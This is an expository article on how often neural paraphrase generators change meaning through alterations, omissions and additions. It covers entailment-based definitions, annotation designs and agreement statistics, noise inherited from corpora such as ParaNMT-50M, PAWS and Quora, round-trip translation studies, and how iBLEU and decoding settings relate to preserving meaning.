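# Meaning errors in neural paraphrase generators and their effect on robustness certificates for text

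## What a paraphrase must preserve and how errors are counted

A paraphrase changes the words or structure of a text but keeps its meaning. A paraphrase generator is a neural model that outputs a rewording meant to keep the meaning of its input. Researchers use these generators to enlarge training data, to refresh test questions that other models may have memorised, and to check whether a system's answers stay the same when only the wording of its input changes. The generators sometimes swap one drug name for another, drop a "not", or insert a cause that appears nowhere in the source. The rate of such errors matters for proofs about text classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories), because a proof of this kind covers every rewording in a set, including any that no longer belong in the original's category.

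Generators come in three main kinds. Encoder-decoder models learn from pairs of sentences already accepted as paraphrases. The encoder turns a source sentence into lists of numbers, the decoder uses these to write a new sentence one word at a time, and training adjusts both until the output resembles the partner sentence. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) used a generator of this kind, T5 further trained on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs from Google. Back-translation needs no paraphrase pairs. One model translates the text into another language and a second translates it back, and the wording changes in the process. An LLM rewriter is an instruction-tuned large language model that a user prompts to reword a text. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) prompted Google's Gemma 3 model to "Rephrase the following text while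 keeping its original meaning", with some directions about format. Apart from that instruction, nothing in the procedure constrains the model to preserve the original meaning.

### Entailment, equivalence and labels

The usual definition of "same meaning" rests on entailment, the relation in which one text must be true if another is. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, put it in logical form. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be formulas for the meanings of two texts, and let B be a stock of background knowledge. The texts are paraphrases exactly when

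(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁,

where ∧ means "and" and ⊨ means "entails". Texts that entail each other are equivalent, and a similar two-way test works for questions. A rewording is meaning-preserving, then, if it is true in exactly the same circumstances as its source and, where the source is a question or a request, asks for the same thing.

Whether two sentences are equivalent depends on the background knowledge B. Amoxil is a brand name of the antibiotic amoxicillin, so replacing one name with the other preserves a sentence's meaning only for a reader who knows that. Two judges who know different things can therefore both apply the definition correctly and disagree.

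The running example is a sentence from an imaginary medical report: "At least 12 of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks." A sound paraphrase would be "Within six weeks, no fewer than 12 of the 40 patients had failed to respond to amoxicillin." Unsound paraphrases contain one or more of three kinds of error. An alteration replaces source content with different content, an omission leaves content out, and an addition, which many authors call a hallucination, introduces content that the source does not support.

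Whether such an error matters to a classifier depends on the classifier's task. A rewording is label-preserving for a task if it has the same correct answer as the source. The table shows one bad rewording of each kind with its correct answers in two yes/no tasks. The source's correct answer is "yes" in both.

| Rewording | Error | Entailment | Does this report treatment failure? | Is this about amoxicillin? |
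|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 12 of the 40 patients did not respond to **ampicillin** within six weeks. | Alteration | Neither way | Yes | **No** |
| At least 12 of the 40 patients responded to amoxicillin within six weeks. | Omission (of "not") | Neither way | **No** | Yes |
| At least 12 of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks **because the bacteria were resistant**. | Addition | Rewording entails source | Yes | Yes |

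None of the three preserves the meaning. For the task "does this report treatment failure?", only the lost "not" changes the label. In a different task, the wrong drug name can change the label while the lost "not" leaves it unchanged. Label preservation is therefore a weaker condition than meaning preservation. A rewording that preserves meaning also preserves the label in any task whose answer depends only on what the text means (unlike "is this formally written?"), but many rewordings that preserve the label change the meaning.

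The direction of entailment gives a rough clue to the kind of error. *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019) describes an entailed text as carrying a subset of the information in the text that entails it. An omission should therefore leave a paraphrase that the source entails but that does not entail the source, and an addition should do the opposite. Negation can reverse this pattern. Deleting "within six weeks" from the running example makes the sentence claim more, since a patient who responded in week eight fits the original but not the shortened version. Entailment can also hold in one direction after an alteration, since "at least 21" entails "at least 12". The sentence with the lost "not" does not contradict its source, because among 40 patients at least 12 can have responded while at least 12 others did not.

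People use a looser sense of paraphrase than the logical one, which requires each sentence to entail the other. Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch (2019), in *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations*, had annotators mark sentence pairs for several relations separately and found that the textbook link between paraphrase and two-way entailment did not hold in their data. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports that in a corpus of this kind, only 64% of the pairs that annotators called paraphrases had entailment in both directions, while 28% had it in one direction and 8% in neither. One of the pairs without entailment consisted of a sentence about getting something and a sentence about having a higher chance of getting it.

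The same shift in meaning appears in the example Verma and colleagues use to illustrate their data. A source sentence about the cost of policing a summit contains "is expected to top $150 million", which the accepted paraphrase changes to "will top $150 million", turning an expectation into a fact. The label is still correct because the task was to decide whether the sentence supports the claim that more than $150 million would "probably" go on security, and both versions support it.

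After crowd workers had passed every rewritten sentence as similar in meaning to its source, Verma and colleagues also checked by hand whether the correct answer to each original entailment problem still applied to its rewritten version. They discarded 52 of 1,178 examples, about 4%, because it did not. If the crowd workers had enforced strict equivalence, this figure should have been zero. The rate could be higher in a generator's raw output, which no human has filtered.

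### What judges are asked

Most studies count errors by showing people an original and a rewording side by side. The simplest design is a yes/no question. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), graduate students with a background in language technology judged 500 pairs of questions. At least three students judged each pair, and a majority vote decided the result. They were to accept a pair only if the rewording "does not add, remove, or change key entities, relations, conditions" or the intent that determines the answer. This criterion is unusual in explicitly covering addition, omission and alteration, but each judge must still decide which details are "key".

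Other designs set a different standard. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests small language models on household chores in a simulated home. Its paraphrases of "put a book in sidetable" include "put a hardcover book in the accent side table" and "is the book in the sidetable yet?" By the logical definition, the first is an addition and the second turns a request into a question. Both are fair paraphrases here, since the agent should do the same thing in response to either one as to the original.

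Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, objects that a yes/no decision hides which features of the wording keep or lose the meaning. Scales recover some of that detail. Short ones run from 1 to 4 or from 0 to 5, with a description for each step. Verma and colleagues had crowd workers use a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a meaning identical to the reference and 0 meant a sentence that was irrelevant or contradicted it. They kept rewordings that scored above 75 and that the workers also found grammatical, which left 1,350 of 2,449 sentences, or 55%. The other 45% is not an estimate of meaning errors, because it includes ungrammatical sentences and because the researchers had already discarded every rewording that shared too many words with its source. A score above 75 also doesn't guarantee equivalence, since a judge may reasonably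 give 85 to a long sentence with one wrong number.

Error tagging, in which the judge marks each error and names its type, is the most informative design and the most expensive. It gives separate rates for alterations, omissions and additions, which no single score can. Such narrow questions can also be easier to agree on than broad ones. In related work by Wahle, two annotators checked whether a model had correctly applied a requested type of rewording, and their agreement reached 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wahle's annotators agreed only moderately on which of several rewordings they preferred.

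Every design also needs a unit for counting errors. The running example contains at least five separate claims: the count, the size of the group, the lack of response, the drug and the time limit. If a rewording gets only the drug wrong, a researcher could correctly report an error rate of 20% by counting these five claims or 100% by counting sentences. The rate also depends on whether the unit is a sentence or a document. If a generator introduces errors into 2% of sentences, independently of one another, the chance that a 20-sentence document contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

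### Agreement between judges

If two judges disagree about a rewording, at least one of them has counted wrongly, or the question has no single answer. The obvious measure is the share of items on which they agree, but it flatters the judges whenever nearly all the rewordings are good, since two people who say "fine" by habit will agree most of the time. The statistic κ (kappa) corrects for this:

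κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each judge says yes. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) shows how much difference correcting for chance agreement makes. One annotator marked 95% of the paraphrases as keeping the intent of the original prompt, and the other marked 91%. At least one of them said yes in 98.5% of cases. Both therefore said yes in 87.5% of cases and no in 1.5%, so they agreed 89% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 87% agreement, so κ is roughly 0.16. Both annotators found bad paraphrases rare, but they hardly agreed on which ones were bad. The error rate is 12.5% if one objection is enough to fail a paraphrase and 1.5% if both annotators must object.

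Agreement is sometimes better than this. For *Brittlebench* (2026), three people rated paraphrases on a five-point scale, with some deliberately faulty ones mixed in to check that they were paying attention. Their raw agreement was 0.892, and κ, in a version that treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.714. The faulty items also raise measured agreement, because they are easy to agree on. Paraphrases do seem harder to judge than the output of related tasks. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares several kinds of generated text, agreement on a different index (maximum 1) was about 0.88 for machine translation and headlines and 0.70 to 0.77 for paraphrases, the lowest of all the tasks. The paper's explanation is that the line between preserved meaning and acceptable variation is often unclear.

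The wording of the instructions can also affect agreement. According to *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), κ fell from 0.81 to 0.72 in an earlier experiment when a set of annotation guidelines was reworded, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

### Repeating a human evaluation

The result of a human evaluation depends on the judges, instructions and sampling, so it may change when the evaluation is repeated. ReproHum, a project that repeats human evaluations in language technology, did this for one paraphrase study. In 2021 Hosking and Lapata built SEPARATOR, a question paraphraser that stores a question's meaning apart from its sentence form. They compared it with three other systems: VAE, a version of the same network without that separation; Latent BoW, which plans the output words first; and DiPS, which picks a varied set of candidates during generation.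 The comparison used 200 questions and all six pairings of the four systems. Three judges saw each original question with two rewordings and chose between them on meaning, for a total of 3,600 choices.

A single question asked judges both how well the meaning survived with no information added and which rewording "is likely to have the same answer as the original". These criteria roughly test meaning preservation and label preservation, and a judge answered both with a single click.

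Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, and Steen and Markert (2025), in *ReproHum #0744-02*, independently repeated the meaning part of Hosking and Lapata's evaluation. Both teams had the original outputs and interface, but they recruited judges on Prolific, whereas Hosking and Lapata had used Amazon Mechanical Turk. The scores below are wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons, so they range from −100 for a system that always lost to 100 for one that always won.

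| System | Hosking and Lapata | Arvan and Parde | Steen and Markert | Outputs identical to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 | 46% |
| SEPARATOR | −6 | 1 | −3 | 7% |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −13 | −9 | 12% |
| DiPS | −39 | −45 | −46 | 2% |

Both repetitions produced the same ranking, and the scores in each had a 0.99 correlation with the original scores. Arvan and Parde's judges preferred VAE in 78.5% of its comparisons, SEPARATOR in 50.7%, Latent BoW in 43.3% and DiPS in 27.5%. Agreement among individual judges was only moderate, with a κ of 0.539. Steen and Markert reported 81.3% raw agreement. Arvan and Parde found the gap between SEPARATOR and Latent BoW statistically significant, but Steen and Markert did not, so the claim that SEPARATOR preserves meaning better than all its rivals except VAE is less well supported.

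The last column of the table explains much of the stability. VAE kept the meaning best because it often returned the question unchanged. DiPS kept it worst, and frequently printed an unknown-word placeholder in place of an important word. Steen and Markert tried replacing the judges with mechanical rules that chose an output that copied the input if there was one, then an output without the placeholder, and otherwise picked at random. The rules came close to the human scores, and only the two middle systems swapped places. So the judges could be consistent largely because many of the choices were easy. Steen and Markert warn that current generators, which rarely make such obvious mistakes, may be much harder to judge reproducibly.

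Forced choice also ranks systems without giving an error rate, and repeating the comparison does not fix this. If both rewordings of a question are wrong, one of them still wins, so VAE's 78.5% does not measure how many of its rewordings were equivalent to their sources.

### What an average conceals

Ratings on a scale measure how well each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, but studies tend to publish the mean. Frank and Afli's PTEB is a benchmark for embedding models, which represent texts as lists of numbers. Gemma 3 paraphrases its test material afresh on each run. To check that the paraphrases kept their meaning, the researchers collected human ratings from 0 to 5 in eight languages, with 50 pairs per language and two ratings per pair. They had decided beforehand that a language would pass if its mean was at least 3. The overall mean was 4.05, and every language passed.

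| Language | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Arabic | 4.43 |
| German | 4.40 |
| Turkish | 4.40 |
| Russian | 4.16 |
| Spanish | 4.01 |
| Swahili | 3.91 |
| French | 3.78 |
| Hausa | 3.34 |

The results are worse when pairs are counted individually. Only 70% of the Hausa pairs reached the threshold of 3, and 13% were worthless, with a rating of 0. The other 87% must have averaged about 3.8, so the typical Hausa paraphrase was decent. In both Swahili and French, 84% of pairs reached the threshold. Frank and Afli had expected trouble with languages where models have little training text, and they call the French result surprising.

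A mean score does not show whether a generator makes small errors in every rewording or severe errors in a few and none in the rest. If 100 rewordings have a mean score of 4.05, every one may have scored 4.05, or 81 may have scored 5 and 19 scored 0. The chance that a given rewording is wrong is very different in the two cases.

Careless raters could explain the zeros, though the study took some precautions. Each batch contained one nearly identical pair and one unrelated pair as a check, and the researchers translated every low-rated pair into English with Google Translate and inspected it. They rejected only one worker, for Arabic. The threshold is also lenient. The instructions to raters followed the researchers' prompts for automatic judges, in which a score between 2.1 and 3 means "somewhat similar with some shared meaning". A pair could score exactly at the threshold without being close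 to equivalent, and the running example with ampicillin in place of amoxicillin would very probably pass. The 30% of Hausa pairs below the threshold are therefore better read as a minimum for the share that departed from the source, at least in the raters' judgment. Most of the benchmark is in English, but only other language models, not people, rated the English paraphrases.

### Why the rates do not share a scale

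These figures do not show which generator is safest. Two of them, 1.5% and 12.5%, came from the same paraphrases and the same two annotators. The 4% and 30% rates are not comparable either. The first is the share of paraphrases that changed one task's correct answer, measured after crowd workers had removed the worst sentences. The second is the share of everything the model produced that scored below a similarity threshold. No formula converts one rate into the other, because the relationship depends on which details each paraphrase got wrong and which details the task needs.

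The error rate depends as much on the mix of outputs as on the question asked. VAE returned its input unchanged nearly half the time, and those copies contain no meaning errors. Verma and colleagues discarded rewordings too close to the source before counting errors, which removes such safe cases. The English collections in PTEB range from sentences of about nine words to news texts averaging 461 words, and each rewording counts as one item regardless of length.

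Readers often cannot sort out these differences from the published papers. Arvan and Parde cite a survey by Howcroft and colleagues of 165 papers with human evaluations of generated text. The papers used more than 200 terms for the qualities under test, and about two-thirds did not define what they had measured. Arvan and Parde also cite a review of 177 papers, of which only about 13% were judged to contain enough accessible information for someone else to repeat the evaluation with confidence. Even the Hosking and Lapata study, which held up so well, was repeatable only because its authors supplied the unpublished batches and interface on request.

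## Errors inherited from paraphrase training data

An encoder-decoder paraphrase generator learns what counts as a rewording from the sentence pairs in its training set. If some of those pairs differ in meaning, training rewards the model for making the same kinds of change. The largest collections hold tens or hundreds of millions of pairs, too many to check by hand. Some of their makers run translation software over bilingual text, and others mine the web for texts that different people wrote about the same thing.

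### Pairs made by back-translation

Wieting and Gimpel (2017) built ParaNMT-50M from a corpus of more than 51 million Czech-English translation pairs, many of them from film subtitles. They translated each Czech sentence into English with a neural system and paired the output with the English sentence already in the corpus. The two English sentences should agree in meaning because both translate the same Czech sentence.

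That reasoning fails if either translation is faulty or belongs to a different sentence. Bilingual corpora sometimes match a sentence with the wrong translation, so the two English sentences are unrelated. Wieting and Gimpel found many such alignment errors among their lowest-scoring pairs. Human translators also take liberties, especially with dialogue. The corpus pairs "so, what's half an hour?" with "half an hour won't kill you." Either line would work in a film, but one is a question and the other a statement. In another pair, "tons and tons of guys" corresponds to "dozens of men". The translation system also makes mistakes.

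*ParaBank* (Hu, Rudinger et al., 2019) used the same method but required or banned particular words to get several rewordings of each sentence. In its worked example, banning "for" and "to" turns "I told her I was proud to work for them" into "I told her I was really proud of working with them", which could describe a colleague as easily as an employee. For part of the corpus, the system had to substitute words from PPDB, a paraphrase database that marks some word pairs as equivalent and others as entailing in one direction only. Because the one-way pairs are not equivalent, substituting them can change a sentence's meaning. Crowd workers rated how close the results were to the originals from 0 to 100. The mean was 80.3 with no restrictions, 77.2 with equivalent substitutes, and 75.7 and 69.8 with the two kinds of one-way substitute.

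### Pairs mined from the web

The question-and-answer site Quora published more than 400,000 pairs of questions, each marked as duplicate or not. The site wanted a single page for each logically distinct question. In line with this aim, *Improve Quora Question Pair Dataset for Question Similarity Task* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2021) defines two questions as equivalent if exactly the same answers would serve for both. Judges did not always follow this definition. They marked "Is universal health care good?" as a duplicate of a question about whether the U.S. should introduce it. They also marked as duplicates two questions about how to get a franchise that differed only in the company, McDonald's or INOX, even though the answer depends on the company.

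Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) name two other mined sources in *PAWS*, captions of the same image and tweets that share a link, but do not audit them. The captions usually come from MSCOCO, a set of photographs for image recognition research. Several people describe each photograph, and they notice different things. One might write "A man rides a horse along a beach" and another "Someone in a red hat by the sea". Both captions can be true of the photograph, but neither entails the other, so a generator trained on such pairs learns to leave out some details and add others. A shared link is even weaker evidence that two texts mean the same thing. Two people who post the same report about antibiotics might write "Amoxicillin failed in at least 12 of 40 patients" and "Another worrying study", which have little in common beyond their topic.

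### What the audits found

The audits of these corpora date from 2017 to 2021 and describe the translation systems and crowd labels of that time. The most detailed is by Wieting and Gimpel, who averaged the word embeddings of each sentence and scored each pair by the similarity of the two averages, with a maximum of 1. Two experts rated 100 pairs from each of five score ranges. A rating of 3 meant the same meaning apart from unimportant details, 2 meant rough equivalence with some important information missing or slightly different, and 1 meant that the sentences were not equivalent. The table's last column gives the average share of three-word sequences that the two sentences have in common.

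| Similarity score | Pairs (millions) | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Shared sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.2 | 4.0 | 92 | 6 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.8 | 53 | 32 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.9 | 22 | 45 | 33 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 14.4 | 1 | 43 | 56 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 18.0 | 1 | 13 | 86 | 0.35 |

Weighted by the size of each range, 16% of pairs are rated 1, 28% are rated 2 and 56% are rated 3. About three-quarters of the pairs rated 1 are in the two lowest ranges, which fits Wieting and Gimpel's description of the noise as largely confined there. But about two-thirds of the pairs rated 2 are in the two highest ranges, and these pairs have missing or changed information, which makes a paraphrase unsound. At least 44% of the corpus therefore fails the strict definition of equivalence.

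Hu and colleagues tested ParaBank on 400 Czech-English sentences of four lengths. At least three crowd workers scored each paraphrase from 0 to 100 for similarity to the original. With no restrictions on word choice, the ParaBank system averaged 79.6, compared with 73.4 for the ParaNMT-50M paraphrases. Its average fell to 66.7 when it had to avoid three of the more common words in each sentence. Hu and colleagues reported only averages, not the share of bad pairs.

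For PAWS, Zhang and colleagues back-translated Wikipedia sentences through German and asked five people whether each result was a paraphrase of the original. The majority said no for 1,376 of 26,897 pairs, or 5.1%. The much higher figures for ParaNMT-50M are compatible with this result, because the PAWS team had kept only pairs with almost the same words and gave the judges only a yes/no choice.

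PAWS was built mainly to collect sentence pairs that share their words but differ in meaning. A program swapped words of the same type within a sentence, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?", and a language model picked out the fluent results. Judges found that 67% of these pairs from Quora questions and 88% of those from Wikipedia were not paraphrases. Such pairs are rare in naturally occurring data. Only about 1,000 pairs in the original Quora data have identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A classifier trained on the original Quora data scored over 90% on it but only 33% on PAWS pairs built from Quora questions.

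Zhang and colleagues also released 656,000 pairs with no human judgments. They initially labelled every back-translated pair a paraphrase and every word-swapped pair a non-paraphrase. If the audited rates carry over, about 5% of the back-translated pairs have the wrong label. *ParaFusion* (2024) describes a considerable portion of PAWS as noisy and the human-labelled portion as high quality, which fits this difference.

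Le and colleagues audited the Quora labels by training a classifier on them and combining it with a rule that compares the people, places and organisations in the two questions. They selected pairs that Quora had marked as duplicates but both checks rejected. In three batches, five crowd workers overturned the duplicate label for 150 of 182 pairs, 384 of 467 and 325 of 385. The checks were therefore usually right when they rejected a label, but these rates of 82% to 84% do not estimate the error rate of the corpus, because the audit covered only suspicious pairs. The first batch came from 14,885 pairs marked as duplicates, so at least about 1% of those labels were wrong.

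The true figure is probably higher, since the method misses any error that the classifier has learned to repeat. For example, Quora labelled two questions as duplicates even though one compared temperatures in the Sahara with those in the Gobi and the other with those in Dasht-e Kavir, and the classifier gave them the same label. Le and colleagues later changed 22,460 labels in the training data automatically, but this number is not a count of errors either. Their formula also adopts the classifier's label wherever the rule finds no conflict, and the crowd workers had not checked the classifier's accuracy in those cases.

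### How the noise reaches the output

Suppose that a share η (eta) of the training pairs is non-equivalent. For a source sentence x, the partner sentences y in the training data then follow a mixture

p(y | x) = (1 − η) · g(y | x) + η · b(y | x),

where g covers only equivalent rewordings and b only non-equivalent ones. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a model q so that it gives the highest possible average log-probability to the partners in the data. With enough data, that average is

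Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x) = −H(p) − KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy of the data, H(p), does not depend on the model. KL(p ‖ q), which measures the gap between the two distributions, is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible fit is therefore q = p, which gives non-equivalent rewordings a total probability of η, since the objective does not distinguish them from equivalent ones.

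A real model only approximates this result. Its training data usually contains one paraphrase for each source sentence, so it has to generalise from similar sentences. It therefore reproduces systematic errors, such as swapping one company for another, more faithfully than random misalignments. The error rate also varies with the kind of sentence, so a generator trained mostly on film dialogue may have quite a different rate on medical reports.

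How often unsound rewordings appear in the output depends on how the software picks it. Suppose η = 10% and the input is the running example, "At least 12 of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks." The model gives three sound rewordings probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, and spreads the remaining 10% over fifty unsound ones at 0.2% each. Sampling, which draws outputs at random according to their probabilities, returns an unsound rewording one time in ten. In ten independent draws, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Beam search builds the sentence word by word and keeps only the few most probable beginnings, so it usually ends near the most probable output. Here that is the sound rewording with a probability of 40%, so the errors usually don't appear, although the model still gives them a total probability of 10%.

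Beam search can also increase errors. Suppose instead that the 90% is spread evenly over thirty sound rewordings, at 3% each, and that 6% of the remaining 10% falls on a single unsound sentence that leaves out "within six weeks". The unsound sentence is now the most probable output, and a search for that output would return it every time, although η is still 10%. This is more likely when the noise is systematic, as it would be if subtitle translators regularly shortened their lines.

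With sampling, η also limits the per-paraphrase error rate ε, the probability that a generated rewording no longer has the source's correct label. When a task's answer depends only on meaning, ε is at most the share of non-equivalent rewordings. If the generator fit all of ParaNMT-50M perfectly, that share would be at least 44%, or 16% if only the pairs rated 1 count as errors.

Models that learned from these corpora behave roughly as the derivation predicts. Hu and colleagues trained a rewriter on more than 50 million pairs from ParaBank and tested it on 100 sentences. With beam search and no word restrictions, its output scored 86.3 for similarity, compared with 81.9 for the translation system that produced its training data. The rewriter scored higher partly because it kept more of the original words. With word restrictions, it turned "Hey, it's nothing to be ashamed of" into "Hey, there's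 nothing you can do about it."

Wieting and Gimpel show outputs from a generator that was trained on ParaNMT-50M and rewords sentences to fit a given grammatical pattern. They consider the meaning preserved. In one example, "with the help of captain picard, the borg will be prepared for everything" becomes "now, the borg will be prepared by picard, will it?" The output adds a question and has Picard do the preparing instead of helping with it. The required pattern may have contributed to these errors as much as the training pairs did.

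### Why filtering leads to copying

Removing pairs with low similarity scores works well against the worst errors but favors near-copies. In Wieting and Gimpel's audit, the share of pairs rated 1 falls from 92% in the lowest score range to 1% in the highest, while the share of three-word sequences shared by the two sentences rises from zero to 35%. Every sentence has a similarity score of 1 with itself, so an exact copy passes any threshold, while a sound paraphrase in entirely new words may fail. As the threshold rises, the remaining pairs look more like copies, and the derivation above applies to them too. If a third of them were near-copies, a well-fitted model would put about a third of its probability on near-copies.

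The filter also misses some errors. An average of word embeddings does not depend on word order, so "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have a similarity of exactly 1. Such pairs seem to be rare in back-translated text, judging by the top range of the audit, but they would be a serious problem in a corpus of swapped words, where the filter would keep all of them.

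### Round-trip translation in 2026

Translation systems have improved since these corpora were built, so back-translation may now be safe. Kopanov and Atanasova (2026), in *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*, tested it on 200 English passages of about 200 to 250 words in ten genres, written by the language models Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. They translated each passage into another language and back ten times in a row, using Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, singly and in pairs, as the intermediate languages. They ran all six routes with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and with Google Translate, accessed through the unofficial program googletrans. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, they ran only two routes, Bulgarian alone and Bulgarian followed by Russian.

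They used xCOMET, a model trained on human ratings of translations, to measure how much meaning remained by comparing each text with a reference. They measured shared wording with BLEU, which counts word sequences in common with the original. A perfect score on either is roughly 1. The table gives the results for the Qwen passages after ten round trips through Bulgarian.

| System | Meaning (xCOMET) | Shared wording (BLEU) |
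|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.640 | 0.656 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.591 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.559 | 0.431 |
| Google Translate | 0.331 | 0.454 |

Google Translate kept slightly more of the original wording than GPT-5-nano but scored far lower on meaning. Kopanov and Atanasova call this a "surface fidelity trap", since anyone who judged by shared words would choose the worse system. Shared wording can mislead in a close comparison like this one, but it is still useful. GPT-4o mini came first on both measures, and on the longer route through Bulgarian and Russian, Google Translate came last on both. After one round trip, a simple count of shared word pairs ranked all four systems in the same order as xCOMET. This problem matters more for filters that accept paraphrase pairs because they share many words.

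Most of the loss came early. GPT-4o mini scored 0.639 after one round trip and 0.640 after ten, so training pairs made with it have nearly the full loss after a single pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost another 5% to 10% of its first score over the remaining passes, and GPT-5-nano lost 8% to 19%. Google Translate's output stopped changing after about five passes, once it reached sentences that it translated back into themselves. The systems ran with different randomness settings, which may explain some of these patterns.

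Genre mattered about as much as the choice of system. News reports did worst with all four systems, followed by creative stories and entertainment reviews. The researchers attribute the news result to how easily proper names, factual claims and dates are distorted. Marketing copy did best with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and technical explanations did best with the other two. With GPT-4o mini and the Qwen passages, marketing copy scored between 0.744 and 0.774 and creative stories between 0.499 and 0.524. The gap between the best and worst genres was 0.32 to 0.36 for each language model and 0.15 for Google Translate. Each genre had only ten passages per source model, so the exact order is uncertain.

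These scores do not measure the share of wrong sentences, because xCOMET also penalises legitimate rewording. The researchers found that some very low scores belonged to largely faithful versions. xCOMET also treats formatting symbols as serious errors, which helps to explain why the Gemma passages, many of which contain headings and italics, scored 0.448 with GPT-4o mini on the route where the Qwen passages scored 0.640. This gap is larger than the one between the best and worst language models in the table. Some low scores do reflect real damage, such as a clause in a property agreement that Google Translate reduced to unintelligible repetition. The study is good evidence that round trips still lose meaning and that the systems differ, but it does not give a value for η.

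### How much LLM rewriters depend on these corpora

The derivation applies most directly to dedicated generators, such as the T5 model that Verma and colleagues trained on PAWS. An LLM rewriter needs no paraphrase corpus; Frank and Afli gave Gemma 3 an instruction and no paraphrase pairs. LLMs' training data may well include translated text and duplicate questions, but developers seldom publish a full list, so outsiders cannot work out η. Later stages of training often reward answers that people prefer, which is a different objective from maximum likelihood. Estimating an LLM rewriter's error rate therefore requires testing its output.

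Researchers now also use large language models to produce paraphrase corpora, as *ParaFusion* did. The same mixture argument applies to a smaller generator trained on such a corpus, with the large model's mistakes in place of the translator's. If the large model changes the meaning in 3% of its rewordings and nobody removes those errors, then η is 3%.

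## The trade-off between varied wording and preserved meaning

Copying a sentence preserves its meaning, as VAE's unchanged questions showed in Hosking and Lapata's comparison, but a copy is useless as a paraphrase. Each change of wording adds a chance of error. Suppose that every edit independently has a 3% chance of changing a sentence's meaning. Two edits then change it about 6% of the time, and eight edits about 22%.

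Real edits differ widely in how likely they are to change the meaning. *Quality Controlled Paraphrase Generation* (Bandel, Aharonov and colleagues, 2022) points out that names and numbers are much harder than other words to replace without changing the meaning, so a sentence full of them has few accurate rewordings. In the running example, "at least" can become "no fewer than", but the 12 and the 40 have to stay, and so does "amoxicillin" unless the reader knows its brand names.

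### Scoring both aims with one number

A common score for paraphrases, iBLEU, tries to capture both aims. It compares a candidate c with a reference r, which is a paraphrase already accepted as good, and with the source s:

iBLEU(c) = α · BLEU(c, r) − (1 − α) · BLEU(c, s).

BLEU averages the shares of the candidate's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the other text, and it penalizes candidates that are too short. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of resembling the reference relative to avoiding copying. The table gives scores for two rewordings of "At least 12 of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks" and for an exact copy. The reference is the sound paraphrase from the first section, "Within six weeks, no fewer than 12 of the 40 patients had failed to respond to amoxicillin." The scores ignore capitalization and punctuation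 and use an α of 0.8.

| Candidate | Overlap with reference | Overlap with source | iBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the source | 0.354 | 1.000 | 0.083 |
| There was no response to amoxicillin within six weeks in 12 or more of the 40 patients. | 0.243 | 0.368 | 0.120 |
| Within six weeks, no fewer than 12 of the 40 patients had failed to respond to **ampicillin**. | 0.935 | 0.315 | 0.685 |

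The sentence with the wrong drug scores much higher than the sound rewording. It overlaps more with the reference and less with the source, so it would score higher at any value of α. The reference would score 0.730, so naming the wrong drug lowers the score by only 0.044. The drop would be slightly larger if "ampicillin" appeared in the source, because the formula rewards words that are absent from the source. Adding more references would raise the sound rewording's score, but the wrong drug would still count as one mismatched word among 17.

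### Controls on the choice of words

A generator writes by choosing one word at a time from a list of possible words with probabilities, and the simplest controls adjust that choice. Temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that after "did not respond to" a model gives "amoxicillin" 90%, "treatment" 7% and "ampicillin" 3%. At T = 2, the probability of "ampicillin", the wrong drug, rises to about 12%, and at T = 0.5 it falls to about 0.1%. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable words, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a set share. With a share of 95%, it would keep "amoxicillin" and "treatment" and rule out "ampicillin".

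Both methods use only probability, so they cannot separate unusual but accurate wordings from errors. A setting that rules out "ampicillin" may also rule out "12 or more" at the start of the sentence. Greedy decoding, the most cautious setting, always takes the most probable word, but it can still make changes of certainty more frequent.

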